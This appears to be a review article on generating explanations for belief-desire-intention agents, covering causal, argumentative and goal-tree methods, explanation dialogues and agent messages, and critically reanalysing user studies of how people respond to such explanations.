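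Under the "but-for" test used in law, an action is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. This test misses the cause when there is a backup. Suppose two colleagues each tell Jo's agent that Ann is out. Without the first message, the agent would still have learned this from the second, so the first message does not pass the test. Under Rostamigiv and Khan's definition, the first message is the cause because it changed what the agent knew. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) proposes a more refined definition based on what would have happened otherwise, but leaves its extension to agents' knowledge for later work.

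### Causes of knowledge and intentions

The effect can also be a fact about an agent's mind. Khan and Lespérance (2021) applied the causal test to knowledge, so that observing something or being told about it can be a cause. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) added motivation. In this model, an agent ranks its goals and intends the highest-ranked ones that are consistent with each other and with what it knows. New information can therefore change its intentions, and so can a request from another agent.

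For Rostamigiv and Khan, an action explains an effect if it caused the effect, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the effect. In their example, a rescue drone can reach its destination through either of two intermediate locations, and initially wants to go through location 1. After take-off, a controller tells it that there is a thunderstorm at location 1 and asks it to visit location 2. The drone flies to location 2 and then to its destination.

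One explanation for the drone's visit to location 2 is that it flew there. Tracing the causes further back requires identifying the intention behind the flight, which Rostamigiv and Khan leave to an unspecified goal-recognition program. If this program identifies an intention to visit location 2, the method finds that the controller's request caused the intention and adds the request to the explanation. A BDI agent's log would be better here than a recognition program because it records the intention directly.

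This explanation omits the storm, which most people would give as the reason for the detour. The controller's warning made the drone give up its plan to visit location 1, but Rostamigiv and Khan find that the request is the *only* cause of its intention to visit location 2. Their drones adopt every request, so the request would have been enough to produce that intention in any weather.

The method also outputs only actions as causes, so it can output a message but not a standing preference for quality. An agent's knowledge in this logic is always true, so the logic can't represent a mistake as the agent saw it, such as walking to Ann's office in the false belief that she is there. This conflicts with the requirement that an explanation take the agent's own view.

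Rostamigiv and Khan also assume that actions have predictable, fully observable effects. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) relaxes the assumption of predictability. When the environment's reaction is unknown, an action is *certainly* a cause if it is one under every possible reaction, and *possibly* a cause if it is one under at least one.

Other causal methods allow causes that aren't actions. *Causal explanations for sequential decision making* covers agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. It models the calculation that produces the agent's policy and identifies the variables whose current values caused the choice, so a standing fact can be a cause. However, the method doesn't use beliefs and desires.

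### Did Ann's absence make a difference?

A but-for test can also check the factors in a goal-tree explanation by changing one fact or preference at a time, keeping everything else the same, and working out where the agent would have gone. The analysis in this subsection is original and not a published result.

Suppose again that Jo has money and a staff card, Ann is out, and the agent goes to the shop. Winikoff's function returns "I had money", "Ann was out", a preference for the shop over the kitchen, and the desire for shop coffee. Now suppose there are two agents. One always puts quality first. The other weighs quality against price with the same points as before, taking off 2 for the shop's price, so the kitchen scores 0, Ann's office 2 and the shop 1.

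| Change | Quality first | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Jo has no money | kitchen | kitchen |
| Ann is in | **shop** | **Ann's office** |
| Jo prefers the kitchen to the shop | kitchen | kitchen |
| No staff card is available | shop | shop |

Money and the preference over the kitchen make a difference for both agents. Ann's absence makes a difference only for the agent that uses points. In general, if the price subtracts w points, Ann's absence makes a difference when w is between 1 and 3. Below 1, the agent would go to the shop even if Ann were in. Above 3, it would go to the kitchen even if she were out.

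The goal-tree function gives both agents the same explanation. A user who hears "Ann was out" will probably expect the agent to go to her office when she is in, which is wrong for the quality-first agent. This is a fault in an explanation meant to help people predict what a system will do.

Deleting the factor would still be a mistake, because ruling out an option can inform a listener even if the agent wouldn't have chosen it. A visitor who knows about Ann's free machine but not Jo's tastes may wonder why the agent didn't use it, and "Ann was out" answers that.

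The but-for test also fails on the visitor's question. The quality-first agent had two grounds for not going to Ann's office, each sufficient by itself, because she was out and it preferred the shop's coffee. It still wouldn't have gone if Ann had been in, and it still couldn't have got her coffee if it had preferred it. Neither ground passes the test alone, so a program that kept only factors that passed would return no reason.

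Ann's absence ruled out her office, because the interpreter checks the options' conditions before it compares the open ones. The preference was never applied and was only a backup, like the second colleague's message. "Ann was out" therefore accurately describes how the agent chose, and is misleading only about what the agent would have done if she had been in.

The explainer should keep the factor and add what the test found: "Ann was out, though I would have gone to the shop anyway." This requires the agent's preference between the shop and Ann's office, which the agent didn't use in this run and may not have recorded. An explainer without that preference should leave out the second half of the sentence. For agents too complicated to work through by hand, simulation can supply the alternative runs. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*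 (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) combines such simulations with a language model that summarises them.

Rostamigiv and Khan's definition distinguishes the two agents without a simulation if each starts out knowing that Ann is in and then receives a message that she has left for the day. This assumes that Jo wants only one coffee, so the goals of getting it from different places conflict. The points agent ranks Ann's coffee first, and the message causes it to intend to go to the shop instead, so the message helps explain its trip. The quality-first agent already intended to go to the shop, so the message does not help explain its trip.

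### Choosing a method

The three methods need different information and treat conflicts between values differently:

| | Goal tree | Arguments | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must specify | the tree, trace, beliefs at each choice and preferences between options | states, the effect of each change on each value, and a ranking of values | every action's preconditions and effects, initial knowledge, ranked goals and the full history |
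| Output | beliefs, desires and valuings | a proposal, the objections to it and why they failed | earlier actions, including messages and requests |
| Conflicting values | reports which option the agent preferred | applies the ranking and keeps the losing side visible | ranks goals and has no separate place for values |

For an existing BDI agent, the goal tree is usually the best choice because much of it comes from the agent's own plans, and explanations drawn from it cover the beliefs and preferences that most users ask about. Arguments are worth the extra work when people are likely to dispute the decision, as they might if a care robot refused someone a pizza. Each person can apply their own ranking to the same arguments and see whether they would have chosen differently. The agent must also use those arguments to make its decision, because otherwise they only defend the decision and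 don't explain it.

Causal analysis suits an investigation with several agents, where it matters who told or asked whom to do what. It can also start from a goal-tree answer. If the goal tree shows that the agent went to the shop because it believed Ann was out, an investigator can then trace that belief to the colleague whose message led to it.

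## Selecting, wording and discussing the reasons

The full explanation of Jo's walk to the shop has five factors, including its preparatory link. A colleague who asks in passing why Jo went there doesn't want to hear all five. A program that answers has to choose which factors to mention, put them into English, and deal with a listener who understands the agent differently.

### Choosing which reasons to give

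Under Grice's maxims, a cooperative speaker gives the right amount of information and is truthful, relevant and clear. Truthfulness is the easiest for an explainer, which can restrict itself to factors derived from the agent's records. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that philosophers need to understand explanation as communication before they can make progress on the rest of the subject. The order is different for software, which must identify what produced a choice before it has anything true to communicate.

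Unnecessary factors can mislead listeners as well as bore them, because listeners assume that the speaker had a reason for including each one. If the agent mentions that Jo had money, they may conclude that this had been in doubt.

Miller's review found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two and tend to favour unusual ones. If Ann is in her office nearly every morning, her absence is worth mentioning, while the money in Jo's pocket probably isn't. A goal tree doesn't record what is usual, but a program could count how often each condition held in earlier runs.

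Winikoff and colleagues treat selection as a separate step. Their 2021 function collects the factors, and a filter then removes some of them. This is a sensible arrangement, because the program can keep the removed factors for follow-up questions and can filter the same set differently for different people. For example, a filter could remove whatever the listener already knows:

| Listener | What remains of the answer |
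|---|---|
| A colleague who knows Jo's tastes and thinks Ann is in | Ann was out |
| A visitor who knows Ann is out and has used the free kitchen machine | I preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's |
| A friend who thinks Jo has spent this week's money | I had money |

A filter that deletes every fact the listener knows can remove too much. Ann knows that she was out, but she may not know that this is why Jo's agent didn't come to her office. If the program deleted that fact, it might have nothing left to tell her. It should delete a factor only if the listener also knows that the agent acted on it. The program also shouldn't cut every answer to one factor, since Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short. When the question names a foil, the program can use the foil to filter factors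 instead of guessing what the listener knows.

### Putting a preference into words

Beliefs and desires need little more than a template, such as "I wanted" followed by the name of a goal. Preferences are harder. The formal factor compares lists like (bad, none, high) and (veryGood, high, low), which nobody would use in conversation. The 2021 algorithm therefore looks at how the agent ranks the attributes and builds a sentence to match. These are its three published examples, with ordinary names in place of the program's:

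| How the agent ranks the attributes | Choice | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality matters most | Shop | The shop has the best coffee, and quality is the most important attribute. |
| Quality and price matter equally, and distance matters less | Shop | I preferred the shop because it beats Ann's office and the kitchen on quality and distance. |
| Quality matters most, but other attributes can override it | Kitchen | I chose the kitchen although its coffee is worse and quality matters most to me, because it was cheaper and closer than the shop. |

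For an agent that always decides by quality, the first sentence is enough for a listener to predict its next choice. Jo starts near the shop, which has the best coffee but charges for it. The second sentence mentions quality and distance, which favour the shop, but omits price, which matters to the agent as much as quality does. A listener could easily think that the shop was no more expensive. Adding "although it costs more" would fix this.

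The sentence about the kitchen includes the attribute that counted against the choice, so it suits a listener who knows Jo's tastes and expected the shop. But it doesn't show whether the kitchen had to be both cheaper and closer to be chosen. A week before payday, the kitchen scores 0 and the shop −1 on quality and price alone under the points system used earlier. An agent using that system would choose the kitchen over the shop even if the kitchen were further away, which a listener couldn't tell from "cheaper and closer".

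The program's own wording is rougher than the table suggests. One answer ends with "I desired to getShopCoffee" because the algorithm copies node names straight into the sentence.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the agent

A filter that removes what the listener knows needs a record of that knowledge. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) give the robot a complete record. The robot has its own model of the task and a second model of how the human sees it. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of every action.

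The robot picks the plan π* that is cheapest in its own model. If π* is also cheapest in the human's model, it needs no explanation. Otherwise the human may wonder why the robot didn't do something simpler, and the robot explains itself by correcting the human's model. An explanation is *complete* if π* is a cheapest plan in the corrected model M:

C(π*, M) = C*(M)

Here C(π*, M) is the cost of π* in M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't justify its plan with a false claim.

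Chakraborti and colleagues' example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The robot picks up a block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem would leave out the tucking. Telling this person one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain the plan.

After that correction, the person still doesn't know that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. If they later learned that the robot must crouch before moving, they would expect a separate crouching step, and the plan would look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true correction can undo it. In this example, a monotonic explanation must state both that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

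If all actions cost the same, another pair would also work: moving requires crouching, and tucking makes the robot crouch. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the shortest explanation may not be unique, and that users value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. Length alone is therefore not enough to choose which explanation to give.

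The method assumes that the robot has the human's model, in the same format as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. They also assume that the human can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, states that taking account of people's cognitive abilities and preferences when explaining is hard even with an accurate model of the listener.

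Another objection is that these models contain nothing about the agent's values. Suppose a visitor knows every fact about the three sources of coffee and expects Jo's agent to use the kitchen because it is free. The visitor has no false belief for the agent to correct. The agent could express its preference as a penalty of 5 points for the kitchen and 3 for the shop, but this would show only that it preferred the shop, not what it liked about the shop.

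*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers this objection in principle by allowing preferences to count as part of the model. The agent could then correct the visitor by explaining that Jo puts quality before price. But the program would also have to know what the visitor thinks Jo prefers, which is probably harder to find out than whether the visitor knows about the staff card. And a visitor who accepts the correction can still think that Jo should save money.

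The same paper uses the user's question to restrict the planning problem, which avoids modelling the listener. "Why not the kitchen?" becomes a requirement that the plan use the kitchen, and the planner can show what would follow. This needs a planner that can produce new plans on request, which most BDI agents lack.

### Finding a disagreement by dialogue

Dennis and Oren also don't assume that the program knows the listener's model. In their dialogue, two participants reveal their views a little at a time until they find where they differ. Each starts with a trace of what they think the agent perceived, believed, planned and did at every moment, and gradually builds a record of the other's trace.

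The agent's program is written in SimpleBDI, a small language Dennis and Oren designed for this purpose. Each plan has a condition, a list of changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. The agent repeatedly perceives its surroundings, selects the usable plan with the highest priority and executes it. Goals are stored as ordinary beliefs.

A dialogue begins with the question of why the agent did, or didn't do, something at a given time. The participants can then make these moves:

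| Subject | Available moves |
|---|---|
| Action | ask why it happened or didn't; reply that it did or didn't |
| Plan | state that the agent selected it; accept this; ask why; reply that one doesn't know the plan, or that one's own plan takes precedence |
| Belief | state that the agent held it, or didn't, over a period; accept this; ask why |
| Perception | state that the agent gained or lost a belief by perceiving something |

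Participants can assert only what is true in their own trace, so Dennis and Oren can prove that if each participant's record of the other starts out accurate, it stays accurate.

In one of their examples, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and a human asks why it didn't make the second move at time 17. The rover asks why the human expected it to. The human cites a plan with three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the drilling site, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but says it stopped believing the terrain was safe at time 15. When the human asks why, the rover says it perceived the change then.

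The human supplied the conditions and the rover disputed only one, so it didn't need to guess what the human had missed. A list of everything the rover believed at time 17 would also have contained the answer, but the human would have had to find it.

Dennis and Oren prove several things about these dialogues:

- A participant can always reply to a move that still needs an answer.
- Every dialogue ends, provided that the program has finitely many plans and conditions. Each line of questioning either closes or goes further back in time, and it can't go back beyond the start of the run.
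- The number of moves grows at most in proportion to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions in a plan, T is the number of moments in the trace and k is the number of plans.
- If the participants disagree about an action, there is a dialogue that traces the disagreement to a plan one of them doesn't know, a difference in priorities or a difference in perception.

The dialogue took 12 moves, well below the upper bound on its length. The rover has four plans with up to three conditions each, and the run has 18 moments up to the one in question, so the bound, g × T × k, is 216.

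The last result guarantees only that a suitable dialogue exists. Participants can also spend many moves asking about points they already agree on. Dennis and Oren therefore add a strategy in which participants ask "why?" only about actions, plans and beliefs they disagree with, and prove that a participant who follows it will still always have a reply.

No person has yet taken part in these dialogues. The "human" was a second program, and Dennis and Oren chose the published examples from many dialogues because the examples made intuitive sense. Dennis and Oren also assume that both participants apply the rules of SimpleBDI without mistakes. A person watching a rover will seldom have a definite view of its beliefs at 18 separate moments, and may forget one or overlook a plan. A dialogue may also reveal only one of several disagreements, so the participants might need to update their views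 and start again.

Preferences get less attention than beliefs. In another example, a robot inspects some barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. Both plans were usable and had equal priority for the robot, but the human thought the wall had priority. The dialogue ends when the human states this. The robot can now identify the disagreement, but it has no move for telling the human that it gave the plans equal priority. Neither participant can ask why one plan should take priority, which valuings would explain.

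### Explanations as messages between agents

The person or program that wants an explanation may not be the one that saw the agent act. Jo's agent might find Ann's office locked and want to know why Ann's agent locked it, so that it can decide whether to wait. In AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues make such a question an ordinary message. They extend KQML, a language for communication between agents that already has message types for telling another agent something, asking it a question or requesting that it achieve a goal. The new types are AskWhy and TellWhy:

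1. The asking agent sends an AskWhy message with an action, the time it happened and, optionally, a foil. It pauses the intention that needed the answer.
2. The other agent computes the explanatory factors and returns them in a TellWhy message.
3. The asking agent stores the factors and resumes its intention. If it receives a TellWhy message it didn't ask for, it stores the contents and carries on.

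These message types have a formal semantics, in which exact rules define how each message changes the agents' mailboxes and intentions. The rule for answering AskWhy requires the reply to contain the output of the explanation function, so an agent that follows the rule can't substitute a more flattering reason. AskWhy works like the existing types of question, so programmers don't have to change the agent's reasoning cycle.

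If the agent didn't perform the action at the given time, it returns an empty set. But a contrastive explanation could also be empty because every factor supports the foil equally well. The asking agent then can't tell whether the action didn't happen or whether it did but nothing separates it from the foil. A separate reply for actions that didn't happen would solve this.

A separate explainer program produces the factors, so the agent's interpreter does not have to be changed, but the agent has to send the explainer its plans and then report its actions, goals and beliefs as it runs. Each action may appear in only one plan, so a programmer who wants to use the same action in two plans has to give it two names.

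The reply also needs more work before a person can use it. In the published example, someone asks why a cleaning robot picked up rubbish at time 2, and even an excerpt from the answer lists eight factors. One is that there was rubbish at the robot's location, and another, that the condition "no rubbish here" failed at the same moment, repeats it. The five desires have labels such as `checkslot_rec`, which the robot's owner wouldn't understand. "There was rubbish here, and I wanted to take it to the bin" would be a much better answer.

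Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect the explainer to ChatBDI, which uses a language model to let people talk to BDI agents in ordinary language. The language model would start from factors taken from the agent's run, though someone would still have to check that its wording didn't add any reasons.

### Different accounts for developers, designers and users

A developer looking for a bug may need details that an owner should never see. Yan and colleagues therefore produce several accounts of the same run, which they call narratives. A narrative is a series of sentences about what the agent did. An explanation of an event consists of the earlier events in the narrative that caused it.

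In their main example, the household robot refuses to bring its owner another beer because of a daily limit of ten. The three accounts of the refusal would be roughly as follows:

| Reader | Account |
|---|---|
| Developer | The robot received a request for beer in reasoning cycle 11, selected a plan whose condition was that the owner had had too much, created intention 59 and sent the owner a message. |
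| Designer | The robot adopted the goal of getting the owner a beer, had no applicable plan for it, and formed an intention to handle the failure. |
| Owner | The robot refused to deliver the beer because the request exceeded the daily limit. |

Each account is built from the one below it. For instance, when the developer's account shows that the robot selected a plan and created an intention for it, the designer's account includes a new intention. The designer's account leaves out the robot's internal operations, such as joining pieces of text to make a message.

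The developer's account helps find errors that produce no error message. Yan and colleagues removed the line that updates the robot's beliefs when a delivery of beer arrives. The robot then ordered more beer instead of serving what it had. The console showed a second delivery but no reason for it. The narrative showed that the robot had selected the plan for ordering, which had the condition that no beer was available. From this, a developer could work out that the belief was out of date.

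The designer's explanations are less detailed. They trace an action to an intention and the intention to a goal, but omit the beliefs that ruled out other plans. When Yan and colleagues ask why the robot sent its refusal, the tool's answer is an intention to handle the failed goal with a plan called `p__3`. A reader can go back through the narrative and learn that no plan was applicable, but not that the owner had reached the limit. Winikoff's function would include the failed condition.

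Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If one event explains another in the designer's account, the events that make up the first should explain those that make up the second. Their own rules don't quite meet this requirement. For designers, an action is explained by a new intention, which is built partly from the selection of a plan. For developers, the rules explain the same action by the creation of a goal and never by the selection of a plan. The two explanations don't contradict each other, but they give different causes.

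The owner's account is the easiest to read but takes the most work to produce. The tool can generate the other two for any Jason agent, but the owner's account depends on what the particular robot is for. Someone has to list the events that matter to its users, decide which events explain which others, and specify how to recognise each from the designer's account. For the beer robot, Yan and colleagues list eight such events and three explanatory links, and leave the mapping incomplete. Their prototype also can't answer questions about why the robot didn't do something, such as bring the beer.

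## Testing the explanations on people

Between 2010 and 2026, researchers ran at least eight studies of how people respond to explanations of BDI agents, with 456 participants in total. Most researchers asked people which explanations they liked or found useful. None tested whether someone who had read an explanation could predict what the agent would do next.

### Preference, trust and understanding

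A colleague of Jo's may prefer the answer "the shop has the best coffee" because it is short and clear. Hearing it may also make her trust the agent more, that is, be more willing to rely on the agent without checking. But she understands the agent only if she can work out what it would do in other circumstances, such as when Ann is in. An explanation can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others.

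Researchers can measure preference and trust with a questionnaire. They can also ask people to rate their own understanding, which is easy but unreliable, because someone with the wrong idea of how an agent works may feel quite sure of it. A better test of understanding is to describe a new situation and ask people to predict what the agent will do.

Trust is appropriate when it matches how well the system works, so a good explanation should sometimes lower it. For example, if a care robot has the wrong diet on file, its user is safer distrusting it.

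### Early tests of beliefs and goals

In their pancake study, Broekens and colleagues tested each of their three templates on ten people, who rated the explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. On average, people rated explanations that gave the parent goal slightly above those that gave the enabling belief or the next goal or action. The best template varied by action, and three of the 11 did better with the next goal. With only ten people per template, the parent goal's slight average advantage could easily be due to chance.

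Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, asked 20 people to choose the most useful of four explanations for each action in a firefighting scenario. The options were the action's parent goal, the goal above that, the agent's beliefs, and a later action made possible by the one being explained. People often chose goals, but they preferred beliefs when the action was one of several alternatives. Hardly anyone chose the later action.

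Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, describes a study comparing 19 children with 19 adults. A small humanoid robot performed actions meant to help children manage type 1 diabetes, and participants chose which of two explanations better helped them understand each action. For example, the robot told a child which glucose reading means that blood sugar is too low. It could explain this by a goal (it wanted to teach the child to detect and treat low blood sugar) or by a belief (it thought the child didn't know which readings to look for). Adults preferred goal-based explanations significantly more than children did.

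The researchers in these studies didn't offer participants a valuing to choose. Each explanation also cited only one kind of factor, so the studies can't show whether people would have preferred a combination.

### Three months with a virtual robot

Kaptein also reports a much longer study, in which 48 children with diabetes, aged 6 to 14, used a health app with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. Each child alternated between three conditions, in which the robot explained itself by stating a goal ("I want you to learn..."), expressed the goal as an emotion ("I would be happy for you if you learn..."), or gave no explanation.

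Kaptein measured how often the children followed the robot's suggestions for tasks, how long they kept playing its quiz, how often they asked for another tip and how often they asked for an explanation. Only the first measure differed between conditions. Contrary to his expectation, children followed suggestions more often when the robot gave no explanation.

According to Winikoff, Kaptein and his co-authors speculated that the explanations may have given children information they already had. A child who can already recognise low blood sugar has a good reason to skip a video after hearing that it is about that. In that case the explanation would have helped the child, even though it lowered the count.

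The explanations were also rather weak. Each activity could serve many learning goals, and the app picked one at random to mention. It may often have picked a goal that mattered little to the child, or that had little to do with why the robot suggested the task. The study is therefore weak evidence that well-chosen explanations discourage people. It does show that researchers should observe what people do over several months, since most of the other studies only asked participants to judge explanations in a questionnaire.

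### The coffee survey

Winikoff and colleagues published the first test of valuings along with the 2018 version of their framework. They recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them the coffee story. They randomly split the participants into groups of 42, 37 and 30, and each group read about a different choice by Jo. Participants scored five explanations from 1 to 5 for believability, acceptability and comprehensibility, and then ranked them.

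Winikoff and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand. The first group, which read that Jo had used Ann's machine, saw these:

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." |
| Vague valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available." |
| Concrete valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." |
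| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room." |
| Goal and belief | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." |

Overall, the concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and belief did best. Two of the groups ranked the vague valuing lowest, and the other ranked the beliefs lowest. The last explanation in the table follows Harbers's default template, and only the third group ranked it significantly below both leading explanations.

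The first group's combination only added "I had no money" to the vague valuing, yet that group ranked it significantly higher than the vague valuing alone. The added belief probably helped because the shop sells better coffee than Ann's machine, so a reader who hears only "the best possible coffee available" will wonder why Jo didn't go there. The belief explains why, and the valuing then makes sense.

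The first group's favourite was the concrete valuing, that Ann's coffee was cheaper than the shop's. This was true, but if Jo had no money, it didn't affect the choice, because the shop was not an option and the agent never compared its prices with Ann's. Readers couldn't have noticed this problem. By the framework's own rules, the explanation should then cite the lack of money and a preference for Ann's coffee over the kitchen's. People can easily prefer an unfaithful explanation, so researchers have to check faithfulness against the agent's records before asking for opinions.

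In each group, between 54% and 69% of participants said they needed no further explanation. About a fifth of each group wanted to continue in a dialogue, and most of the rest wanted to see the source code.

### A phone that buys a bus ticket

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested a different story on 74 people. SAM, an assistant on a smartphone, buys its owner a bus ticket home without being asked, although the owner usually walks or cycles. SAM's explanation can include the following factors:

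- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was;
- a valuing: the bus was faster than walking, and SAM thought speed mattered most to the owner;
- a desire: SAM wanted to let the owner catch the bus;
- a preparatory link: the owner needed a ticket to take the bus.

Participants ranked five explanations, shown in random order, that each used one or more of four kinds of factor. They liked beliefs with the valuing best. The valuing alone and the explanation with all four kinds of factor came next, with no significant difference between them. Beliefs alone and beliefs with the desire came last.

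To estimate what each factor contributed, Winikoff and Sidorenko gave every explanation a score s and assumed that the probability of a person ranking explanation i first is

P(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

where the sum runs over all the explanations on offer. The same formula then applies to the second choice, among the remaining four, and so on. Each kind of factor adds a fixed amount to the score, and adding an amount b multiplies the odds of preferring the explanation by e^b:

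| Factor | Added to score | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | 2.40 | +1,002% |
| Beliefs | 0.82 | +127% |
| Desire | 0.54 | +72% |
| Link | −1.16 | −69% |

The 1,002% increase multiplies the odds by about 11, so about 92% of people would prefer an explanation that included the valuing to one that was otherwise identical.

The true figure may also be lower. Winikoff and Sidorenko also fitted the same kind of model to whole explanations. There, beliefs with the valuing scored 0.475 above the explanation with all four kinds of factor, and beliefs alone scored 1.077 below it. These two explanations differ only in the valuing, so its effect should be 0.475 + 1.077 = 1.552, which multiplies the odds by 4.7, an increase of about 370%. With five explanations and four kinds of factor, the two analyses are the same model written in two ways, so they should agree, and it isn't clear why they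 don't. Valuings come well ahead of beliefs and desires on either figure.

The story also favored the valuing. Walking was possible, so the lack of a bicycle couldn't explain why SAM chose the bus over walking, and only the valuing did. The survey therefore supports mentioning a valuing when the agent chose between available options, which is when the framework already produces one.

The evidence against links is much weaker. Only one explanation had a link, and it was the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. The link was also fairly obvious, since most people know that a bus passenger needs a ticket. People might find a link more useful when the connection is less familiar, as with the staff card and the kitchen machine. Winikoff and Sidorenko recommend more testing before anyone drops links.

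They also asked people whether they trusted SAM because it could explain its actions. The answers correlated moderately with trust in technology generally (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match). Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that general trust influences trust in a particular system but doesn't determine it. They argue that the influence runs in this direction because people answered the questions about technology before they met SAM. However, their description of the survey puts those questions at the end. If that description is right, reading about SAM could have affected the answers about technology.

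### Contrastive answers against full ones

Winikoff tested contrastive explanations, which are shortened by using a foil, on people recruited through the survey website Prolific. Of 161 respondents, he excluded 30 who failed attention checks, such as a question about whether autonomous systems should be made out of cheese, and another 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. That left 104 people. Trust was also one of the main outcomes, so excluding people for their answers about it could have affected the results, though it's hard to say in which direction.

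He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The averages he reports imply that about 35 people remained in each group. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and rated each system. At the end, all of the participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred:

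| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | all the ingredients were at home | contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | it had no mixer | contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | it had a spatula | full |
| Flew towards a charging station | it wasn't at the charging station | full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | it was with the rescuer and had supplies to deliver | neither |
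| Flew towards a supply depot | it had no supplies and wasn't at the depot | neither |

Winikoff suggests that people liked a contrastive explanation less when its foil was not the alternative they had in mind. The foil for using the spatula was tossing the pancake in the air. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation included.

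The charging station scenario is an even clearer case. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew off to charge, so the natural question is why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the answer is that its battery was low. The contrastive explanation used charging the battery as its foil, so it left out the low battery and included only the fact that the drone had not reached the charger yet. The preference for the full explanation was strongest in this scenario.

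The full explanation was always listed first, which may have influenced the choice, but its position can't explain why preferences went in opposite directions.

### Trust, with and without an explanation

After the third scenario for each system, participants rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The median ratings were:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
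| Drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The full group has two possible values because Winikoff reports its medians in one order when comparing it with the contrastive group and in the reverse order when comparing it with the group that got no explanation.

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust was lower with full explanations than with none, but the difference wasn't significant, so Winikoff goes further than his test supports when he writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust.

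Winikoff did find a significant difference in a separate question, about whether the system had done what it should. In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that it had than people who read none. This suggests that explanations may sometimes hurt, but the evidence is modest. He asked the question in all six scenarios, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

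The contrastive group rated its understanding higher than the full group did in only one scenario, with a p-value of 0.04. If explanations made no difference and the six tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The difference in trust is more convincing because it appeared for both systems and remains significant after correction for two tests.

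### The explanations that participants read

The 12 explanations, which Winikoff prints in an appendix, cite beliefs and desires but no valuings. The study therefore can't show whether valuings increase trust, or whether a contrastive explanation works better when it includes a valuing. This is a large gap, because valuings were the most popular factor in the survey about SAM.

The full explanations for the last two scenarios also appear to contain a mistake. They give the drone's task as guiding the rescuer, but it had agreed to deliver supplies. Software generated the factors and someone then put them into English by hand, so either step could have introduced the error. The contrastive explanations leave out the factor about the task.

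If participants saw the text as printed, people in the full group read a false reason in two of their three drone scenarios just before they rated their trust in the drone. Their lower trust may be a sensible reaction to a drone that seemed confused about its job. The pancake robot result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that contrastive explanations increase trust.

Some of the full explanations are also repetitive. To explain why it takes ingredients from the cupboard, the robot says that it hasn't collected the ingredients, that it hasn't collected everything it needs, and that it wants to collect everything it needs. The study compares contrastive explanations with unedited full ones, so removing the repetition without using a foil might bring the same benefit.

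### When a robot should explain itself

A robot that explains every action would soon become annoying. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from several academic institutions when they would want an explanation from a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full.

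Each participant read at least three of six such scenarios and rated how surprising the robot's behaviour was, from 1 to 5. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If Wang and colleagues entered the ratings in their model as 1 to 5, it implies that 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would still want an explanation, compared with 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3.

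These figures are less precise than they appear, since the 120 responses came from 33 people and the analysis seems to treat the responses as independent. The basic result is still plausible.

Participants also rated six types of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| Content | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered to the decision | 4.38 |
| Those facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
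| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

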